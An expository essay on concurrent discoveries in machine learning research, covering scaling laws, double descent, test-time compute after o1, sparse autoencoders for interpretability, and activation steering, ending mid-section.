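*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to another choice by Kaplan's group, which left embedding parameters out of its parameter counts. These parameters give each token in the vocabulary its initial vector. They are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's. One of OpenAI's smallest models had two layers, vectors of length 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the group counted only about 6% of its parameters. Leaving out the embeddings gave cleaner trend lines but distorted the comparison between small and large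 models.

Kaplan and colleagues warned in the OpenAI paper itself that two of their laws contradicted each other at very large scale. If the amount of training text grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as still far off. Gopher's training compute reached two-thirds of that amount at the end of 2021.

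By then Kaplan's advice had become standard practice. GPT-3, Gopher and AI21's Jurassic-1 were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, though their sizes ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters. These models worked well, so the mistake was not obvious. Checking the advice required hundreds of training runs, which few organisations could afford, and a laboratory that planned to train its largest model only once had no second run to compare it with. Kaplan's paper had probably also discouraged further work on the question. Rosenfeld's formula could not easily have exposed the mistake because it was based on such small experiments.

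### Double descent

Statistics textbooks traditionally warned that a model with too many parameters will overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training data and does badly on new examples. By this account, test error should first fall and then rise as the model grows. In double descent, the error rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model grows further.

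A tiny example shows why. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but the single training example is wrongly labelled 1.

1. A model with one parameter multiplies its one input by a weight. If the input in the training example is 0.1, only a weight of 10 fits the label. For a new input of 1, the model predicts 10, which is badly wrong.
2. A model with two parameters has a second input, which is 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights now fit. The smallest such pair is about 0.1 and 0.99. For a new example with both inputs equal to 1, the model predicts about 1.1.

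The first model has exactly as many parameters as examples, so it can fit them exactly only by using an extreme weight. The second can spread the error over two small weights. In a linear model like this, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the smallest exact solution, even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Larger neural networks are more complicated, but they also tend to settle on relatively smooth solutions.

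Physicists had found this peak long before deep learning. In *A brief prehistory of double descent* (2020), Loog and colleagues trace it to work by Vallet and others in 1989 on simple linear classifiers. The physicists usually kept the model fixed and added training examples. The error rose as the number of examples approached the number of parameters, then fell. Pattern recognition researchers later studied the same effect under the name "peaking". In these simple models the peak depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, so changing either number can produce it.

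Three groups brought double descent into deep learning. In October 2017, Advani and Saxe posted a mathematical analysis showing that the danger of overfitting was greatest when the numbers of parameters and examples matched. In October 2018, Spigler, Geiger and others compared the peak in test error to jamming, the point at which loose grains become packed too tightly to move. Belkin and others named double descent that December and showed it in several kinds of model, including neural networks and collections of decision trees.

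The later cluster only partly duplicates the 1989 result. Someone who wanted to know why a linear model fails near the threshold could have used the physicists' work. But Belkin's group made the broader claim that the second descent often takes the error below the best point of the first, and that this helps explain why very large networks work. When Loog's group pointed out the earlier results, Belkin's group replied in a letter subtitled *Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon*.

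The modern papers are closer to one another. Kaplan and colleagues cited Advani and Saxe together with Belkin's group as having found a "jamming transition", the term used by Geiger and others. This suggests that at least some readers saw a single phenomenon. It's less clear how independent the groups were, since Advani and Saxe's preprint was public a year before the other two appeared. The groups also had an obvious common reason to look, because by 2017 engineers were routinely training networks with more parameters than examples, which should have failed according to the textbooks.

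Engineers could easily miss the double descent peak in ordinary work. Kaplan and colleagues didn't see it in their language models, and noted that it may appear only after far more training than usual. Stopping a run when its error on held-out data begins to rise also makes the peak harder to see.

### Test-time compute before and after o1

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model performs to answer a question. One way to increase it is to sample many answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time. The difficulty is recognising a correct answer. Tests can do this for programs, but many other problems require a verifier, a second model trained to score answers.

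Three academic papers on test-time compute appeared within a week in 2024. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and others, came out on 31 July. It showed that an openly available model could fix 15.9% of a set of software bugs in one attempt, and 56% when allowed 250. Wu, Sun and others followed on 1 August, and Snell, Lee and others on 6 August. Both groups studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation when answering, and found that a small model with a good search method could often beat a much larger one.

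The papers by Wu's and Snell's groups are very probably concurrent discoveries of that general finding, since a week is too short to copy work of this kind. Both followed earlier work on verifiers and on voting among sampled answers, but their search methods differ. Snell's group also found that extra search did little for the hardest questions.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the training method and hid the full reasoning from users. This contribution differed from those of the academic groups, which had mostly searched among the outputs of models trained by other means.

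On 20 January 2025, a month before their papers on sparse attention, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5. Both companies described their training in detail, and the methods are very similar. In each, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program checks whether each is correct. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For example, if a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and one solution out of four is correct, the average is 0.25. The correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it.

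Neither R1 nor Kimi k1.5 used a model to score each reasoning step or a tree search over possible steps, although many outsiders had guessed that o1 depended on one or both. R1 and Kimi k1.5 are therefore a clear case of concurrent discovery relative to each other, and either report alone would have given other developers a working method. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had both seen o1, so their results don't show that two groups would have found the method at that time without it.

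### Duplication after a rival's demonstration

R1 was partly an imitation of o1 and partly a reinvention. DeepSeek copied the goal, and OpenAI had revealed in its announcement that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning could achieve it, which removed much of the risk from an expensive project. DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked, but it had published one important part, the comparison with a group average, in February 2024, seven months before o1.

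Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote after the release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is good evidence of independent discovery, because he knew how o1 worked and had no obvious reason to credit a competitor. OpenAI also told reporters it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. If so, DeepSeek's models relied partly on OpenAI's even if it found the method independently, though DeepSeek had no access to o1's full reasoning.

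The timing suggests that o1's demonstration mattered a great deal. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model ten weeks after o1, Alibaba released one eight days later, and Google followed in December. Some of these projects may have begun before o1's release in September, but the companies would have been less likely to finish so close together without a common signal.

Secrecy leads to duplicated work when a company shows a result without publishing the method. Its competitors learn that the result is possible, which gives them more reason to work on the problem, but they still have to solve it themselves, so several do the same work at once. Publishing the full method would prevent much of this duplication.

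OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) created a similar situation on a smaller scale. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report gave the law's form and showed that the prediction was accurate, but it left out the fitted constants and GPT-4's size. Any competitor that wanted to make such a forecast had to train its own series of small models.

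Secrecy also makes duplicates harder to judge. Outsiders can't compare R1's training method with o1's, so Chen's remark remains the best evidence of how similar they are. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described its method, but did not release the training data or code. Within about a week, the software company Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to recreate the missing parts.

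## Sparse dictionary learning for interpretability, 2021 to 2026

Interpretability researchers study a trained network's activations to try to work out what it computes. In the autumn of 2023, two teams published much the same method for splitting a language model's activations into parts that people can understand. One team was at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other was a collaboration of researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and several smaller organisations. Both teams built on the same preliminary report, and members of each read drafts by the other, so they were less independent than most of the pairs above. The second result was still a useful check on the first.

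### Superposition and how to undo it

Many neurons, each a single entry in a hidden layer's activation, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to interpret, although they are the obvious unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

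One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Arabic script. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third feature is active, with strength 5, the activation is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both neurons respond, although each also has its own feature. The first two features, active together with strengths 3 and 4, would give the same activation. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. One active feature is then a much more likely explanation of (3, 4) than two.

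A sparse autoencoder looks for such explanations. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually larger than the activation it studies. The first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of strengths cᵢ, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ. The set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

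‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, is the L1 penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer features.

With α = 0.1, the possible explanations of (3, 4) compare as follows.

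1. Features one and two, with strengths 3 and 4, rebuild the activation exactly. The penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.
2. Feature three alone, with strength 5, also rebuilds it exactly. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.
3. Feature three with strength 4.95 leaves an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total of 0.4975.

The objective picks the right feature but slightly underestimates its strength. This bias, known as shrinkage, later led several groups to redesign the penalty.

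In this example the directions were given, but a real autoencoder has to learn them from millions of unlabeled activations. Researchers then look at the text on which each feature is active and try to say what it represents.

### From the visual cortex to transformers

The idea of describing a signal with a few elements from a large set came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex represents images with a sparse code, in which only a few of many cells are active for any one image. A model trained to encode photographs this way learned elements much like the patterns that real cells respond to, known as their receptive fields. Later researchers applied sparse coding, and in one case a sparse autoencoder, to the vectors that language software uses to represent words.

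In 2021 Zeyu Yun and others, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer. According to Bricken and colleagues, the dictionary Yun's group used had fewer directions than the activation had dimensions, so it could not have included all the features of a network in superposition.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that superposition can arise in small networks during training if the useful features are sparse. It also listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, extract the features from an ordinary model with dictionary learning, or combine the two.

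Anthropic spent considerable time trying to train models without superposition, then gave up the approach. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Each input has one of four equally likely features, which determines the next token.

1. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model knows the answer a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
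2. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The second neuron is harder to interpret but gives a lower loss, so training favours it. Preventing superposition would therefore not be enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons, which left dictionary learning as the remaining approach.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The directions it learned closely matched the real ones, which surprised them a little because an autoencoder might have rebuilt the data well from the wrong directions. The match held as the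 L1 penalty varied by almost a factor of ten. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive, but they published anyway so that others could start work.

A researcher from another group commented on the report that their group had been running similar tests and had clear results on synthetic data, but not yet on real activations. That comment may be the only public record of this near-duplicate.

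Sharkey's group continued with a tiny language model in January and February 2023. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge listed 31 of the features they found, including Greek letters, commas after numbers, and the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr". They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. Their plans included studying larger models, automating the labelling, and showing that the features were easier to interpret than neurons or random directions, and the two papers of autumn 2023 did all three.

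### The two papers of 2023

The EleutherAI collaboration published first, in September. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Anthropic's paper followed about three weeks later, on 4 October, and studied an MLP layer, the hidden layer of neurons that follows attention in each transformer block.

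| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, with 70 million or 410 million parameters | A one-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activation | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 entries | MLP layer with 512 neurons |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Dictionary size, relative to the activation | Half to 8 times | 1 to 256 times, mainly 8 times (4,096 features) |
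| Activations used for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Who scored interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | A human and Claude |

With tied weights, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. It takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, adds a trained constant called a bias, and sets any negative result to zero. In the example above, the dot products of (3, 4) with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. A bias of −4 turns these into 0, 0 and 1, which identifies the right feature but recovers only a fifth of its strength. An untied encoder could use vectors five times as long and a bias of −20, giving 0, 0 and 5.

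Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights partly to save memory and partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, replicated Anthropic's core results on another one-layer model. He found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was only 0.5, where 1 means they are the same, and concluded that the weights should stay separate.

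The collaboration also had trouble with MLP layers, where many features were dead, meaning they never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Untying the weights helped. Anthropic had much more data and regularly reset features that had stopped firing, but its main dictionary still had 168 dead features and 292 that almost never fired, together about 11% of the total.

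Both teams scored interpretability with versions of a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published that May. Cunningham and colleagues applied it in three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads five fragments of text on which a feature is strongly active, and writes an explanation such as "legal terms and court case references".
2. GPT-3.5 reads only the explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on ten other fragments, five with high activity and five random.
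3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, the features scored far higher than the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as independent component analysis, the better of the two older methods, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

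Anthropic relied most on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 162 features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not guess what a typical neuron represented. Claude then used written explanations to judge which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

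A feature can be easy to describe without affecting the model's output, so both teams also changed features and observed the result. Cunningham and colleagues had the model complete sentences. In one example, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". They also ran the model on the same sentence with a different name and copied some of the feature values from that run into the first. Changing a few features shifted the prediction as much as changing many directions from principal component analysis, one of the two older methods.

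Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in detail. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random initialization and found a feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

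Neither dictionary fully reconstructed the model's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream activations in layer 2 of the smaller Pythia model with their reconstruction, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing.) Anthropic's reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provided, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The two measures aren't comparable, because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, whereas a transformer can make some predictions without its MLP layer.

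The main result of both papers is that the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models are more interpretable than neurons. Either paper could have introduced the method to other researchers, so they are duplicates in that respect. Each also has a result that the other lacks. Cunningham and colleagues traced a circuit of features through several layers, and Anthropic found that features split as dictionaries grow. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three.

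### How independent the teams were

Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, a member of Cunningham's team published a comparison. He wrote that both teams had followed the interim report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed each team was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work.

Trenton Bricken commented on the interim report, according to its acknowledgements. He was also the first author of Anthropic's paper, and its statement of contributions credits him with first implementing sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and arguing for them. So he knew of Conjecture's work early on. But some of the influence may have gone the other way, since the interim report cites a 2022 paper by Bricken and others on how autoencoders trained with added noise learn sparse features.

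The two teams had more contact in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues thank Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions of their paper, and Bricken and colleagues thank four of that paper's five authors for comments on their own. Each team therefore knew about the other by the time it published.

The gap was also longer than the September date suggests. Cunningham's team had reported more than 600 apparently interpretable features on 5 July 2023 and the first automated scores on 17 July, so the main result was public almost three months before Anthropic's. Anthropic's paper cites these posts, but Anthropic's team probably did not get the result from them. The team had changed project leaders once, trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations and built an interface for browsing the features of 90 dictionaries, so it had most likely started well before July.

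The two teams described each other's work generously. Bricken and colleagues called the other project a "parallel investigation" and credited Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was treating them as one option among several. Both papers followed up on the interim report, and they were probably a concurrent discovery, with some exchange of drafts near the end.

Sharkey, who supervised Cunningham's project, later estimated that the interim report had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. He had a reason to give a high figure, because he was defending Conjecture's criticized policy of publishing rough results quickly. Even so, the figure is modest, which fits the other evidence. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already recommended dictionary learning, Bricken was interested in sparse features, and a third group was running the same kind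 of test. The estimate is still only one participant's guess about what would have happened without the report.

### A race or a replication

In response to the comparison, one reader wrote that the field was in a period of multiple discovery, with many teams racing for easy results. The reader argued that no single team was critical, so slowing the research would require stopping all of them.

This description fits the step taken in 2023, when either team could have been removed and the method would still have appeared by the autumn. It is harder to apply to the earlier work. Conjecture and both later teams started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, so their overlap is weak evidence of how soon anyone else would have made Anthropic's original argument. The field was also very small. Anthropic (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, had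 perhaps 50 full-time positions, and its own team had 17 people. Removing a third of the researchers would probably have delayed something, even if others had found the first result.

The second result was valuable partly because it confirmed the first, though the reply also treats it as redundant. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might not carry over to deeper models. A one-layer transformer is unusually simple because each feature acts almost directly on the prediction. They cited the work on models with several layers as a reason for more confidence. Their own results came from the MLP layer, where Cunningham's method had struggled. Because the teams had chosen different models and layers, their agreement was stronger evidence than an exact repetition would have been, although both used text from the same public collection, the Pile.

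### Three laboratories scale up

Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to require a lot of computation. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would have 1 million features. The encoder and decoder would each need 10,000 weights per feature, or about 20 billion parameters in total. The researchers thought training an autoencoder might take more computation than training the model itself.

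Three large laboratories trained sparse autoencoders on their own language models in 2024. In May Anthropic published results from Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. In June OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Google DeepMind released several hundred autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI published too close together for either to have copied the other's whole project, but both took the obvious next step after the 2023 papers.

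The laboratories differed in how they enforced sparsity. OpenAI dropped the L1 penalty and kept only the k largest feature strengths for each activation, a technique that Makhzani and Frey had used in autoencoders about ten years earlier. For example, if the strengths are 3, 4 and 5 and k = 1, the autoencoder keeps the 5 and sets the others to zero. This method avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Google DeepMind's gated autoencoder addressed shrinkage by separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength.

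The groups also borrowed openly from one another. Rajamanoharan, who helped develop the gated version, explained how to combine it with a new sparsity penalty from Anthropic, which removed the need to fix the length of the directions or reset dead features. Staff moved between groups too, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) lists Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the rival paper, among the contributors to its dictionary learning work. From then on, the two lines of research were less independent, so agreement between them was weaker confirmation.

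Outside readers admired the scale of Anthropic's results but questioned how useful the features were. Burget, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that the three autoencoders averaged up to 300 active features per token, whereas the usual rule of thumb was 20 to 100. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* considered a feature that appeared to represent errors in code but was also active on many things that were not errors. A safety system that shut the model down whenever the feature fired would raise too many false alarms, and raising the threshold would make it miss real errors.

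### Features in untrained networks

A more basic doubt came from a test on networks with random parameters. These networks have learned nothing, so an interpretability method meant to reveal what a network has learned should give clearly worse results on them.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others on copies of those models with randomised parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were ones on which the feature was active.

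For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could still produce low scores, since they fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's initial vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

The explanation seems to be that the average score did not distinguish between the kinds of features the autoencoders found in random and trained networks. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few tokens. A feature that fires every time the word "nature" appears is easy to explain, but it only shows that the word was in the input. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

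Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of its one-layer transformer. The resulting features responded either to single tokens or to patterns the researchers couldn't interpret, and they concluded that training had created richer structure. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference between trained and random versions of their smaller models. The two studies are compatible, but the reassuring result from the small model did not hold in larger ones.

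Text may be a special case. Any given word or concept appears rarely, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve this sparsity. They cite a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

### Whether the features are unique

Another assumption behind the method is that one correct set of features exists. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford, points out that even a perfect reconstruction with a fixed level of sparsity does not determine the features uniquely. EleutherAI compared autoencoders trained from different random starts and reported that the learned features do not always correspond.

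Part of the problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word does. Different autoencoders can divide inputs among their features in different ways and reach about the same loss.

This complicates, but doesn't refute, the matches Bricken and colleagues found between two transformers, which they took as a sign that the features had some existence beyond a single model. EleutherAI notes that the result may depend on the type of autoencoder, and that earlier work found autoencoders with an L1 penalty to be quite stable. If so, some of the designs that replaced the L1 penalty in 2024 may have made the features less reproducible.

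Researchers can also test the method on a model whose features they know in advance. A March 2024 report examined a network trained on the board game Othello, where the state of the board gives a list of features to look for. Sparse autoencoders found only 9 of the 180 features on that list. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give the method lower priority, after simpler classifiers trained directly on activations had done better at detecting harmful requests. AxBench, another comparison from that year, found sparse autoencoders weak at steering a model's output.

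Researchers continued to work on the method in 2026, and some tried to have AI systems discover better versions. One researcher said that the old dictionary-learning algorithms one such attempt drew on were already circulating in 2024. He also suspected that many gains from this kind of automated research were noise. An AI system can try far more ideas than a person, so some will score well by luck unless the final test uses data that played no part in the search.

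### What the agreement of 2023 could support

The duplication in 2023 probably made the method look somewhat better supported than it was, at least to anyone who only counted papers. The teams used different models and layers, so their agreement was good evidence that the result was not specific to one network. But both trained on much the same objective and used versions of the same automated scoring. If features could score highly merely by being easy to describe, the second paper would not reveal the problem.

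The team's first automated results, from July 2023, had hinted that the outcome was sensitive to the scoring method. The team's features in the residual stream did no better overall than the stream's individual dimensions. They did better only when the team scored the high-activity and random fragments separately. Some dimensions stayed active throughout certain passages, so a vague explanation such as "numbers and lists" was enough to tell those passages from random ones and earn a good combined score.

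The researchers acknowledged these limits. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark", without a systematic way to recognise good features, and that they trusted no measure more than human judgement. Sharkey suspected that autoencoders miss the features that matter most to a network's computation.

As well as scoring features, both teams tested them by changing them, and the model's predictions shifted in ways that fitted the features' explanations. This held for the Arabic script feature and for the names in the sentences about Alice and Bob. Heap's results don't undermine this evidence, because a random network makes no sensible predictions for a feature to influence.

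## Activation steering, 2020 to 2026

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. The sparse autoencoder teams of 2023 used a form of it when they changed a feature to see how the model's output would shift. Researchers published four versions of the method between May and December 2023. Two of them share an author, and the later papers cite the earlier work, so they do not count as four independent discoveries. Other researchers had already tried most of the steps separately, some of them on images instead of text.

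### How to make a steering vector

Alex Turner and four others described the simplest version of activation steering in an online post in May 2023. In August they expanded the post into a preprint, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). They first worked with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its residual stream has 1,600 numbers for each token, but in the post they explained the method as if there were only one.

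Suppose someone wants the model to bring up weddings when it continues the text "I love dogs".

1. Run the model on the prompt "wedding" and record the activations just before layer 6. In the post's example, these are −10 for a marker that opens every text and 36 for "wedding".
2. Run the model on a contrasting prompt, such as a single space. The opening marker gives −10 again, because no earlier token can affect it. Say the space gives 6.
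3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, which leaves 0 and 30. This is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a coefficient that sets the strength. A coefficient of 2 gives 0 and 60.
5. Run the model on "I love dogs" and add these numbers just before layer 6. If the activation for "I" was 5, it becomes 65. The remaining layers then run as usual.

In symbols, the new activation is

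h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two contrasting prompts and c is the coefficient. The formula also works without a contrasting prompt, but Turner's group found that subtracting one did less damage to the model's abilities.

With a vector made from "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The group had picked this example from 30 attempts, and most of its other examples from three each. It also reported failures, including that it spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French and could not.

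A more systematic comparison with prompting found that adding a wedding vector had a more selective effect than inserting the word "weddings". The vector lowered the model's perplexity on sentences about weddings by 12.5% and hardly changed it on other sentences. Putting the word in front of the text lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences by 11% but raised it on the others by 13%.

### Smile vectors and other precursors

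Subtracting one vector from another to isolate a meaning was a familiar technique by 2023. In 2013, Mikolov and others showed that word embeddings support a kind of arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

Researchers then did the same with image generators. In 2015, Larsen and others found directions for visual attributes in a variational autoencoder. The following year, White computed a "smile vector" by averaging the latent vectors of smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. Adding it to another face's latent vector made that face smile. White also noticed that women in the photo collection smiled more often than men, so a smile vector made from unbalanced groups also made faces less masculine.

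Plug and Play Language Models, which Dathathri and others presented in 2020, steered a language model with a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment. As the model generated text, the system repeatedly ran backward passes to compute the gradient of the classifier's score, then adjusted the model's activations to raise that score.

Subramani and others came closer to the later method in 2022. They added a random vector to the residual stream of a small GPT-2 model and adjusted only that vector by gradient descent until the model produced a chosen sentence. They could also change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting such vectors. Each vector required its own round of training, whereas Turner's group got each vector from two ordinary runs of the model, so a person could try a new one in minutes.

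### Four versions in 2023

In June, a month after Turner's post, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), at Harvard, published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making a model's answers more truthful. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) followed in October from a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented a more thorough version of Turner's method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Many papers cite this one under Panickssery's earlier name, Rimsky.)

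| | Activation Addition | Inference-Time Intervention | Representation Engineering | Contrastive Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public | May | June | October | December |
| How the vector is found | Difference between two prompts | Average difference between true and false answers | Main direction in which activations for paired prompts differ | Average difference over many pairs of prompts |
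| Where it is added | Residual stream at one layer, near the start of the text | Selected attention heads, at every new token | Depends on the control method | Residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt |
| Model | GPT-2 XL, later others | LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna | Several, including chat models | Llama 2 Chat |
| Behaviour | Sentiment, topic, style | Truthfulness | Honesty, power-seeking, emotion and others | Seven, including refusal and sycophancy |
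| Example of effect | Over 90% of completions about weddings, up from about 2% | Score on a truthfulness test up from 32.5% to 65.1% | Accuracy on the same test up by 18.1 percentage points | Score for hallucinated answers up from 0.54 to 0.78 |

Contrastive Activation Addition continues Activation Addition. Turner is the last author of the December paper, which presents its method as similar to his earlier one but less noisy, because it uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, answered "A" in one and "B" in the other, and one of the answers shows the behaviour. The vector is the difference between the activations at the answer letter, averaged over the pairs.

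The October paper is also partly follow-up work. Zou and colleagues cite Turner's posts, earlier posts by Panickssery and the Harvard paper, and say they are building on this line of research. They added a different way to find the direction and a wider range of applications. Their basic method collects differences between activations and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which those differences vary most. They also proposed methods that tune the model itself.

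### Truthful heads

Turner's and Li's versions are the only pair in the table that could be a concurrent discovery. They look quite different at first because Li's group at Harvard worked on attention heads. A transformer layer has several of these heads, each of which performs its own attention lookup in parallel with the others and produces its own output.

The group used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its method has four steps.

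1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many heads were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the best heads, 48 in the main experiments. For each of them, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones.
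4. While the model writes an answer, shift the output of each chosen head in that direction at every token.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by always replying "I have no comment". On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, steering doubled this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain was smaller on plain LLaMA. Steering was also compared with putting example questions and answers in the prompt, with each method limited to 5% of the questions. Steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, the example prompt raised it to 49.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%.

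Li and colleagues also tested a more direct choice, the direction the probe had already learned. It scored 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference between averages and 31.2% for a random direction. The part of their method that worked best was therefore also the part most like Turner's.

Each attention head's output passes through a fixed matrix and is then added to the residual stream. As Li and colleagues point out, shifting several heads in a layer by fixed amounts is therefore the same as adding one constant vector to the residual stream at that layer. Turner's method also adds fixed vectors to the residual stream, so the choice of heads makes less difference to the operation than it seems to. The two methods differ in how they find the vector, how many layers they change, and whether they repeat the change for every new token.

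### How independent were Turner and Li?

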